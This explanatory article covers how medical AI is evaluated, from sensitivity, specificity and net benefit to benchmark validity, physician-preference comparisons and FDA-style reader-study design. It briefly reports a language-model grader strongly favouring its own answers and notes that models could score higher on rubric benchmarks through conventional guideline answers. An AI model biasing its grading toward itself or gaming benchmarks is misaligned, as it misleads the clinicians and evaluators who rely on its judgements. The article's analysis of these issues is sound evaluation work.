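# Does more accurate medical AI help patients? How studies with clinicians test it

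## The steps between a more accurate AI and a healthier patient

Medical AI is software that has learned from large collections of past cases to do part of a clinician's work. Some systems read images and mark possible problems, such as a cancer on a mammogram or a bleed on a brain scan. Others are language models trained on text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer clinical questions and draft notes. Developers usually test both kinds on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases or questions with agreed answers, and report how often the software got them right.

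An AI can become much more accurate without making patients healthier. For a patient to benefit, a clinician has to look at the output and give it the right amount of weight, someone has to order the biopsy or start the drug, and the drug has to work. A second line of research therefore gives clinicians the AI and measures how it affects their judgements, their decisions and eventually their patients. Radiology has the most of these studies. In other fields, doctors have adopted AI faster than researchers have tested it. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* (2026), cites an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of 1,700 doctors used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% used it in direct patient care. He finds very little evidence that language models have improved health outcomes.

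### Measuring accuracy

To score an AI, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available answer for each case. It may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up, or the verdict of an expert panel. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. The prevalence, or share of people who have the disease, is then 1%. Comparing the AI's results with the reference standard sorts everyone into four groups.

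| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the person | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| AI does not flag the person | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI classifies as positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so a change in how common the disease is does not by itself change either one.

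It does change how often a flag is correct. Of the 575 people flagged in the top row, only 80 are ill, so 86% of the flags are false alarms, even though the AI has respectable scores on both measures. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describe a real algorithm, cleared for sale in Europe and the United States, that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. In a hospital where 3% of the scans contain such a clot, 63% of its flags are false alarms. If half the scans contained one, which is roughly the mix in studies that companies submit to regulators, the figure would be about 5%.

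Most image-reading AI produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The ROC curve plots this trade-off, and the area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing two models, but a clinic runs its software at one threshold, and Klontzas and colleagues caution that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning.

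All of these numbers describe standalone performance, the accuracy of the AI with no clinician involved.

### From output to outcome

An AI's output affects a patient's health through the clinician's judgement, a decision about what to do, and the treatment itself. Every diagnostic test works through the same steps, and people who study tests had described them well before AI arrived. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) drew on a large set of trials that had randomly assigned patients to different tests and followed them through treatment.

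In some of those trials, better detection led to better outcomes. Fluorescence cystoscopy, which makes early cancers in the bladder lining easier to see, found substantially more lesions than ordinary white light. Surgeons treated the extra lesions at the first diagnosis, and the cancer came back less often.

Doctors may not act on accurate test results. In a trial of PET scanning in lung cancer, the scans identified patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but just as many had their chests opened because surgeons still wanted to confirm the scan by operating. A fast genetic test meant to tell viral from bacterial chest infections did not lead to earlier treatment, because physicians preferred to wait for the slower bacterial results. Patients may also fail to benefit even when the doctor does everything right. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test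 accuracy reviews* (2016) points out that a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists.

The PET trial is useful because the investigators recorded decisions as well as operations. This let them attribute the failure to the surgeons' preference for operating, not to the scanner. If they had counted only operations, they could not have ruled out either explanation.

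### Fryback and Thornbury's six levels

The practice of testing this chain one step at a time comes from radiology. According to a letter in the medical journal JAMA, *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback at the University of Michigan developed and piloted a hierarchy of efficacy between 1971 and 1973 for a study by the American College of Radiology. Fryback and Thornbury published the version that lasted in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). It has six levels, and success at each is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at those above.

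Two groups have since adapted the hierarchy to AI. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, list typical measures for each level. Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, match the levels to study designs. The table draws on both papers.

| Level | Question | Typical measure for AI | Kind of study |
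|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the software run reliably? | Error rate, reproducibility | Technical tests on stored images |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Is the output right? | Standalone sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Benchmark study |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Do clinicians judge cases differently? | Radiologists' accuracy with and without AI | Reader study |
| 4. Therapeutic | Do patients get different care? | Treatments and follow-up tests | Study in live care, ideally randomised |
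| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Survival, illness, quality of life | Randomised trial or cohort study |
| 6. Societal | Is the gain worth the money? | Cost per year of healthy life gained | Economic evaluation |

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without AI, outside patient care. A cohort study follows patients whose clinicians did or did not use the AI, with no random assignment. Boverhof and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imagined AI for stroke. It must first process brain scans consistently, then find the blocked arteries. If it does, radiologists may reach the diagnosis sooner, more patients may have the clot removed, and fewer may end up with lasting brain damage. They also add a seventh level, which is whether the AI works in a particular hospital, with its own patients and workflow, because results from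 one hospital may not carry over to the next.

Most published research covers only the lower levels. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers, published up to March 2023, on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. They found none for a third of the products. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier survey, 57% measured standalone accuracy and about 24% reached level 3 or higher. That 24% includes reader studies, so the share that measured anything about patients' health was smaller.

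Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, object to the word "necessary" in the 1991 formulation because accuracy is only one of four routes by which a test can affect health. The other three are the safety of the test procedure, the speed of the results, and the test's effect on how patients and doctors see the illness. Their example of speed is bedside ultrasound for injured patients in the emergency room. In one trial it cut the average time to surgery from 166 minutes to 57, and patients had fewer serious complications. A test can also harm patients by changing how they see their illness. In a trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite in the 2012 paper, people with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain afterwards than people who only saw a doctor.

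The objection is right if level 2 of the hierarchy means "more accurate than before", because an AI that reads scans no better than a radiologist could still help by moving an urgent scan to the front of the queue. The objection doesn't apply if level 2 means "accurate enough to act on".

### Ten more cases, one more patient

This example uses the 10,000 people in the first table and a hypothetical new version of the AI that raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

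The new version flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease, 10 more than the old one. Readers accept 5 of those 10 flags and dismiss the rest as nothing. Of the 5 patients, 4 get timely follow-up, and the other misses an appointment or sits too long on a waiting list. Of the 4, one is better off because of the earlier diagnosis. The other three might have a tumour too slow to cause trouble, one that would have come to light in good time anyway, and one already beyond treatment. Written out, the number of patients who benefit is

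10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 1

where the factors are the people screened, the prevalence, the gain in sensitivity, and then the shares of flags accepted, of patients followed up and of those patients who benefit.

Because the factors multiply, a weak one late in the chain reduces the benefit to patients as much as a weak one at the start. A detector with 100% sensitivity would flag 20 more cases than the old version and help two patients. The 90% version would also help two if readers accepted all ten of its extra flags. Acceptance can be lower than the half assumed here. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 54 studies, includes a decision-support system that identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as standard care did, but clinicians accepted 22.1% of its alerts.

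Now suppose the new version also loses one point of specificity, going from 95% to 94%. It flags 594 healthy people, 99 more than the old one, and someone has to review all of them. If readers dismiss nine in ten of the extra cases, about ten more healthy people still go on to further tests, while one more patient benefits. That may be acceptable if the further test is an ultrasound but not if it is a lung biopsy. Summary scores hide this tradeoff. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, rises from 0.75 to 0.84 here because it weights the two equally, so Klontzas and colleagues advise against using it uncritically.

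Researchers usually know least about the last factor. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, note that the extra cases a better test finds probably differ from the cases older tests found, so a treatment that worked well for the earlier group may help the new one less. For instance, breast MRI shows spots of cancer that conventional imaging misses, and women with those findings often have more extensive surgery. When Staub and colleagues wrote, it was still uncertain whether the larger operation improved these women's health.

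### Clinical outcomes and proxy outcomes

Only the final figure in that calculation is a clinical outcome, meaning something that matters to the patient, such as death, illness, complications or the failure of a treatment. The ten flags, five acceptances and four follow-ups are proxy outcomes, which stand in for a clinical one. Staub and colleagues trace the warning about proxy outcomes to a 1977 study of CT head scans, in which Fineberg and colleagues called a change in treatment plans a "way-station measure" on the road to patient outcome. Staub and colleagues say a change in care is a fair proxy when the new test is more accurate and the resulting changes in care make people healthier. The second condition is easy to believe when the change is one fewer invasive procedure, but much harder to be sure of when the change is more treatment.

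*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI that reads electrocardiograms. Doctors newly diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. The AI led to more diagnoses, but this doesn't show how many of the additional patients lived longer or felt better. Speed can also mislead as a proxy for patient benefit. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, led a large English trial in which AI sped up the reporting of chest X-rays but not the diagnosis of lung cancer.

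Researchers rely on proxies for patients' health because these outcomes are common and appear quickly. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers 20 studies. Thirteen measured parts of the care process, such as time to diagnosis, and 4 recorded what clinicians did in response. None measured patients' health, although two had enrolled more than 25,000 people each.

Clinical outcomes are also hard to change by enough for a trial to detect. In a 2017 *systematic survey of randomized trials* of diagnostic tests, 12 of 103 trials found a statistically significant effect on an outcome important to patients, and only one of the 41 that reported deaths found an effect on them. Some of those tests may have had no effect, but Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks also point to dilution. If a new test is 20 percentage points more sensitive and 20% of the patients have the disease,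 the gain can change treatment for only 4% of patients in the trial, and including the other 96% makes any effect harder to detect. In the screening example, the better AI flags 10 more sick people in 10,000, or 0.1%. A trial that finds no effect on health may therefore have had too few patients to detect one.

### Time and workload

If AI helps a radiologist read scans just as well in less time, the radiologist and the hospital benefit even if no patient's health changes. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (2025) reviews 38 studies of AI in everyday use. Of the 31 that reported on efficiency, 22 found an improvement, 7 no change and 2 a loss.

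Randomised trials have tested note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record. One trial described in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to neither for 12 weeks. Both products lowered the physicians' scores for task load, and one cut the time they spent on documentation by 9.5%. Another trial, with 66 primary care clinicians over 24 weeks, found lower scores for exhaustion and disengagement from work.

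These are good reasons to buy software, but they have little to do with accuracy. They can also conflict with it, since each of the 99 extra false alarms in the screening example takes up some of the reader's time.

### Covering the whole chain

A single study can in principle measure how an AI's output affects patients' health, and the agencies that advise health systems on what to pay for want more studies that do. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compared the guidance of seven such agencies. All seven hold that accuracy alone cannot show that a test is clinically effective, and all prefer trials that randomly assign patients to different tests and then measure their health.

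The agencies differ over what to do when no such trial exists, which is usually the case. The British, American and Australian agencies accept linked evidence. They take each step from whatever study measured it and join the steps in a model, much as in the multiplication above but with measured values. Germany's agency relies mainly on direct evidence and may commission new research where that is missing. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks favour modelling, because a trial large enough to be conclusive often costs too much and takes too long.

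Linking is cheaper and faster, and it can use good benchmark and reader studies that already exist. But its result is only as reliable as its least reliable factor. If readers accept half of the AI's correct flags in an experiment but only a quarter of them on a busy ward, the estimated benefit will be twice the real one, even if the sensitivity is accurate.

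## Reading a benchmark result

A linked estimate of benefit usually starts from a gain measured on a benchmark. The value of that gain depends on the task. A model that classifies patients as ill or healthy can mislead in different ways from one that finds articles or answers questions in words.

### Classification

The AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including those no clinic would choose. If a new model improves only at thresholds where it also flags most of the healthy people, its AUC rises and no patient is better off. To compare two models at the threshold a clinic will use, someone has to decide how many false positives one more true positive is worth. Net benefit builds that decision into the score:

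net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which the clinician would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. The formula calculates this weight as p/(1 − p), which here is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

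Suppose a hospital runs models A and B on the same 1,000 patients at p = 10%, and B has the higher overall AUC. The counts are invented.

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 180 | 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060 |
| Model B | 82 | 270 | 0.082 − 0.270/9 = 0.052 |

Model B finds two more patients but adds 90 false positives, which cancel out ten true positives, so model A is the better choice. Model A's score of 0.060 is equivalent to finding 60 patients per 1,000 with no false positives. Flagging nobody scores 0, as does flagging everybody if 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill. Model B would be the better choice only for a doctor willing to accept more than 45 false positives for each extra patient found.

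All this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease, and likewise at other levels. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a clinic that acts at 10% would no longer act on patients whose original score was between 10% and 20%. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that calibration matters more than accuracy for safe decisions, although it is hard to achieve and verify.

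Calibration and sensitivity can both change when the software moves to a new hospital. A model trained on one hospital's records may have learned patterns specific to that hospital's scanners, patients and doctors' habits, and testing it on more cases from the same hospital will not reveal this. A test at hospitals that supplied none of the training data gives much stronger evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

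A benchmark result may hold only for a certain stage of care. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals about models whose performance depends on clues that clinicians' own work has left in the record. Suppose a model predicts serious infection well because the record shows that a doctor has ordered a blood culture. By then, the doctor already suspects an infection. An hour earlier, when a warning would have been more useful, the order would not have been in the record.

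The reference standard can also be wrong. If 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test set are mistaken, an AI that gets every case right scores 90%, and one that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes scores 100%. A two-point gain near the top of the scale could therefore come from more accurate diagnosis or from repeating more of the labellers' mistakes. The risk is lower when the labels come from biopsies or long follow-up than when they come from one radiologist's report.

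### Retrieval

A search tool returns a ranked list of articles for a doctor's question, and developers score the top of that list. Recall at k is the share of all relevant articles in the collection that appear in the first k results. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the relevant articles in the top ten | 1, 6 | 3, 5, 8, 10 |
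| Recall at 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Precision at 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Precision at 1 | 100% | 0% |

System B has twice system A's recall among ten results, and its developer could truthfully advertise that. But a clinician who opens only the first result gets a relevant article from system A and an irrelevant one from system B, so the extra recall doesn't help her. *Utilization of the PICO framework to improve searching PubMed for clinical questions* similarly notes that clinicians often want a few good articles, while researchers need to find all of them. System B would suit someone writing a systematic review, and it might also suit a language model that reads all ten results before it answers.

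The number of records a clinician has to read to find a relevant one depends on the search's precision. *A comparison of patient, intervention, comparison, outcome (PICO)* calls this the number needed to read. It equals 1 divided by the precision, so a precision of 0.2 means reading five records. Ordinary searches required much more reading in 2015, when *An experimental search strategy retrieves more precise results than PubMed and Google* tested 312 questions about treatments. The number needed to read was 25 with the narrow clinical filter in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and 50 with the broad one. More than half of the Google searches found no relevant, high-quality article.

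Better filtering may not lead to better answers. *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* found that practising clinicians answered no more questions correctly with PubMed's clinical filters than with its main search, though the study included fewer searches than the roughly 1,000 planned.

### Exam questions

Language models have made their most publicised gains in question answering, many of them on exams. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data. The standard benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of 14 models scored 7.7 percentage points above the human expert score of 87%.

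When good models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, it is hard to tell them apart. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models of 2025 on the Japanese national medical exam. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, with no statistically significant difference between any two.

A high score might also come partly from familiarity with the format. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The medical problems were unchanged, but all six models scored lower, by 9 to 38 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, fell only from 93% to 84%.

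The experiment is good evidence that those scores overstated what the models could do, but weaker evidence about the tools doctors use today. The sample was small, no doctors took the altered test for comparison, and the two reasoning models' scores fell least, which suggests that newer reasoning models' scores would fall less than the average for the six.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies to medical benchmarks a concept that psychologists developed for questionnaires. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they have to show that a depression score reflects depression and not something else. Three kinds of evidence help show how valid a medical benchmark is: whether scores predict performance on real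 cases, whether the questions cover the work that doctors do, and whether models that are better at the work rank higher on the test.

Alaa and colleagues compared models' scores on MedQA with their performance on records from a large academic hospital. For each exam question, they found ten patients whose doctor's notes named the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer, then tested whether models could identify it from the notes. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and 28% on the patients. Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so the ranking reversed. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it was right about the matching patients 29% of the time, barely more than its 28% overall.

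These figures probably make MedQA look worse than it is. Unlike the patient notes, the exam offered answer options. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the notes, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. The experiment still shows that a hospital can check a benchmark against its own records, which few had tried.

Coverage is easier to check, since it only requires counting. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 questions of the kind that patients ask, from six public benchmarks. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of them, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Only 5.2% included laboratory results, and fewer than 0.7% involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A good average on these benchmarks therefore provides very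 little information about the underrepresented topics, though the paper does not claim that models do worse on them.

### Rubrics

Many clinical questions have no single right answer, so newer benchmarks score free text against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. In the best known, OpenAI's HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks answers against them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

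Kaul and Khurshid point out that a grader can agree with clinicians and still be wrong. They looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The two clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of these, and there was no independent source of truth to show who was right. Even assuming that all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1 could have been right in as few as 66% of the cases or as many as 100%.

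Rubrics also tend to reward following guidelines. In a later version of the benchmark for medical professionals, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In studies of actual practice, doctors follow guidelines 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures come from ignorance or habit, but some reflect good judgement about an unusual patient.

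One example from Kaul and Khurshid, taken from a published case, is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. One of her heart drugs had caused the swelling, and a doctor had prescribed a diuretic to treat it. Her physician recognised the side effect, stopped the heart drug, lowered the diuretic dose and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, a language-model tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, produced a guideline-based plan that raised the diuretic dose. A rubric built from the same guidelines might well have given that plan a good score. This is only one case, chosen to make a point, but it shows how a model could score better on the benchmark by giving more conventional answers.

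Which model scores highest can also depend on the benchmark. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this comparatively small medical model beats GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on a hard subset of HealthBench. But it trails the leading commercial models by about 10 points on diagnosis and next steps in cases published by the journal JAMA. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends reporting scores separately for each kind of skill, because an average over mixed tasks would hide a difference like this one.

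### Physician preference

Another approach is to show doctors the answers and ask which they prefer. Two studies published in 2026 used this approach to compare general models with tools built for clinicians, and reached opposite conclusions.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published theirs in *Nature Medicine* in June. They compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a widely used medical reference work. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items:

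| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude and OpenEvidence differ by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, while the gaps on HealthBench are much larger. But both question sets are public, and the study's peer reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the answers in training (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and 12 clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. The general models did better again, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google Search.

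The other comparison came out in favour of OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, call their question set Real-POCQi. It holds 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. The graders were 149 physicians who saw two unlabelled answers side by side, on questions from their own specialty. The main score was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy it was +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. (Feng and colleagues note that some people call this measure "net benefit" too, but it has nothing to do with the formula above.)

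| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | An enterprise version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 clinicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer alone | Choose between two answers |
| Preferred systems | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each case, the questions had come from the kind of tool that scored best. Both results could be right if doctors bring different problems to a chatbot than to a reference tool, and each tool handles its own users' questions best. Feng and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it because the full set of 100 questions was not public. Their own results on HealthBench questions are some evidence against it, since OpenEvidence still led there, though by a smaller margin.

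Both studies also raise questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* paper, alleging that its authors had asked for access to the company's software for a competing product and been refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the authors had disclosed their relevant interests. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool's lead was smaller among those who did not.

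Preference is a noisy measure even without these problems. Two physicians who graded the same pair of answers agreed only modestly beyond chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify. Length also mattered, as every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which may explain part of its poor results. Length does not explain why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

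Replacing the physicians with language models would be cheaper but less reliable. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models grade the same pairs, the models' grades mostly matched the physicians' on the best system but often differed on the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This also matters for the *Nature Medicine* study, which used a panel of three AI models to grade the benchmark answers.

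Neither study measured whether doctors who read the answers made better decisions or whether patients recovered faster. For the real queries, the graders' opinion was the only reference standard in both studies. A hospital could reasonably use the studies to decide which tools to try, but not to estimate how many patients would benefit.

### Choosing candidates and justifying deployment

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, argue that developers and hospitals should use benchmarks to pick out promising models, but not to justify putting a model into use. Their main reason is that many models with top scores have done badly at clinical tasks that seemed closely related to the benchmarks, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. They call for more prospective studies, which collect data as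 clinicians use the AI, and for policies that reward developers for running them.

Alaa and colleagues also distrust exam scores, but they conclude that researchers should build better benchmarks and prove that they work. In their proposal, hospitals would test public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well the scores predicted performance on real cases. No patient data would have to leave the hospital, and developers could pick the benchmarks that predicted performance well at hospitals like the ones they want to serve. The practical argument for this is strong, because anyone can run a benchmark, while most researchers cannot install a model in a hospital to see what happens.

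Benchmarks could also make more use of what happened to real patients. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 reusable benchmarks about treatment that were based on patient outcomes. They suggest having models predict the results of completed randomised trials, so that answers are checked against outcomes instead of opinions.

Better benchmarks of this kind would give hospitals a better shortlist, but they would still leave out the clinician. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how much leaving out the user matters. They used an experiment in which accuracy fell from 95% for language models alone to 34% for members of the public who used them. They attribute about 31 points of the drop to patients' own wording and back-and-forth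 conversation, which a better benchmark could include, and the other 30 to what people did with the answers. This split comes from a single experiment and may differ elsewhere, but no benchmark can measure the second part, because it depends on what users decide.

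## Designing a reader study

Some companies have to test their AI with clinicians before they can sell it in the United States. Federal rules on medical image analyzers, which mark possible abnormalities on images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, require test results showing that users perform better with the software, not just that the software is accurate on its own.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products, and its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to produce such results. The guidance isn't binding and covers only software that draws attention to part of an image, but most of the design choices in it arise in any reader study. A company can run a trial in live care, but when a disease is rare, that can take an impractical number of patients, so companies typically run a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. Several readers judge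 many past cases, and the analysis accounts for differences among readers and among cases so that the result applies to similar readers and cases.

### Readers

The readers should resemble the people who will use the software. If a company plans to sell to general radiologists but recruits breast specialists, the study could miss a real benefit, because specialists may make fewer errors for the AI to correct. Recruiting from a single clinic is convenient, but the FDA warns that a few readers with similar training may not represent users elsewhere.

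Readers also need to practice with the software and the rating scale on cases that will not appear in the test. Otherwise they may still be learning while the researchers measure them. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers who were new to breast MRI improved during the test, although nobody told them whether their answers were right. Experienced MRI readers did not improve. If readers in a study did all their unaided readings first, this kind of learning would look like a benefit of the AI.

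### Cases

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. A study with 100 cancers would need 20,000 mammograms, and 20 radiologists reading each one with and without AI would produce 800,000 readings. Researchers avoid this by using an enriched sample, which has a much higher share of disease than in the clinic. With 100 mammograms with cancer and 100 without, the same radiologists would need 8,000 readings.

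Some results from an enriched study don't apply to the clinic unless researchers correct them. For instance, researchers have to recalculate the share of positive calls that are correct, using a prevalence figure from outside the study. Enrichment can also change how readers behave, and no simple formula corrects for that.

Researchers may also add unusually difficult cases, such as scans with small colon polyps. The FDA calls this stress testing and encourages it because it shows how the software performs on important subgroups and can make the study smaller. But if the AI helps most with difficult cases, the study will overstate its benefit to ordinary patients. The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, because a set of cancers that the AI had caught and radiologists had missed would make almost any product look good.

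The choice of healthy cases also affects the specificity a study measures. Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, ran five reader studies with mammograms from a large trial comparing digital mammography with film. In one study, the trial's doctors had judged most of the healthy women's mammograms normal. In another, they had asked for further tests after nearly all of them. Cancers made up roughly a quarter of the cases in both studies. Radiologists' specificity on the digital images was 59% in the first study and 41% in the second.

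### The reference standard

For cancer, the usual reference standard is a biopsy for diseased cases and a period of follow-up for healthy ones. Including only patients who had biopsies would be simpler, but it would introduce verification bias. The study would leave out cancers that every doctor had overlooked, as well as most healthy people, since doctors rarely biopsy someone whose scan looks normal.

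Some conditions have no decisive test, so a panel of clinicians has to set the reference standard. The FDA says the panel's members should not also be readers in the study, because they would then be marked against their own opinions. Researchers should report how many experts took part, what information they had, and how the panel settled disagreements. If the experts often disagreed, the margin of error around the result should be wider. Keeping the AI's output from the panel is also safer, because experts who have seen it may agree with it more often.

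### Showing the AI's output

Some software acts as a second reader and shows its marks only after the clinician has finished a first reading, while software for concurrent use makes them available from the start. A study should follow the product's instructions, because a result from one arrangement may not hold for the other. It should also use the product's real output, since deliberately wrong advice is for experiments on how clinicians rely on AI.

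The FDA suggests a sequential design for AI used as a second reader. The clinician records a judgement, then immediately sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. The two judgements are only minutes apart, so there is little random variation between them, and researchers can see exactly which answers changed after the clinician saw the output. However, a second look might help even without AI. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less willing to call a case positive the first time, which exaggerates the AI's benefit. To discourage this, researchers can randomly select some cases that a reader will never see with the AI, and reveal which ones only after the first reading.

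The comparison is usually with one clinician working alone. The FDA also allows a comparison with two clinicians, which makes sense for screening programmes where two people already read every mammogram.

For concurrent use, the FDA suggests a crossover design. Each reader sees every case twice, in separate sessions:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | Without AI | With AI |
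| The other half | With AI | Without AI |

When readings with and without the AI are balanced across sessions, any effect of tiredness or practice in one session applies equally to both conditions and cancels out. But a reader's judgement changes from week to week, which adds random variation, and readers may remember the cases. A reader who remembers where the AI put its mark can use that help in the unaided reading, which makes the AI look less useful than it is.

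Researchers therefore leave a gap, called a washout, between the sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but little evidence supports any particular length. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, searched the literature up to March 2010 and found no study that had compared different gaps. In the one experiment designed to test memory, eight radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic 14 to 36 months earlier. One radiologist recognised a single mammogram and reported it incorrectly. This suggests that radiologists eventually forget most screening cases, but it doesn't show that four weeks is long enough, especially for a memorable case.

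Readers can't remember a case from an earlier reading if they each see it only once, either with the AI or without it. But the readers or the cases then differ between the two conditions, so the study needs more readers and more cases to be equally precise. This design is most useful in live care, where it may not be feasible to have several clinicians read the same patient's scan.

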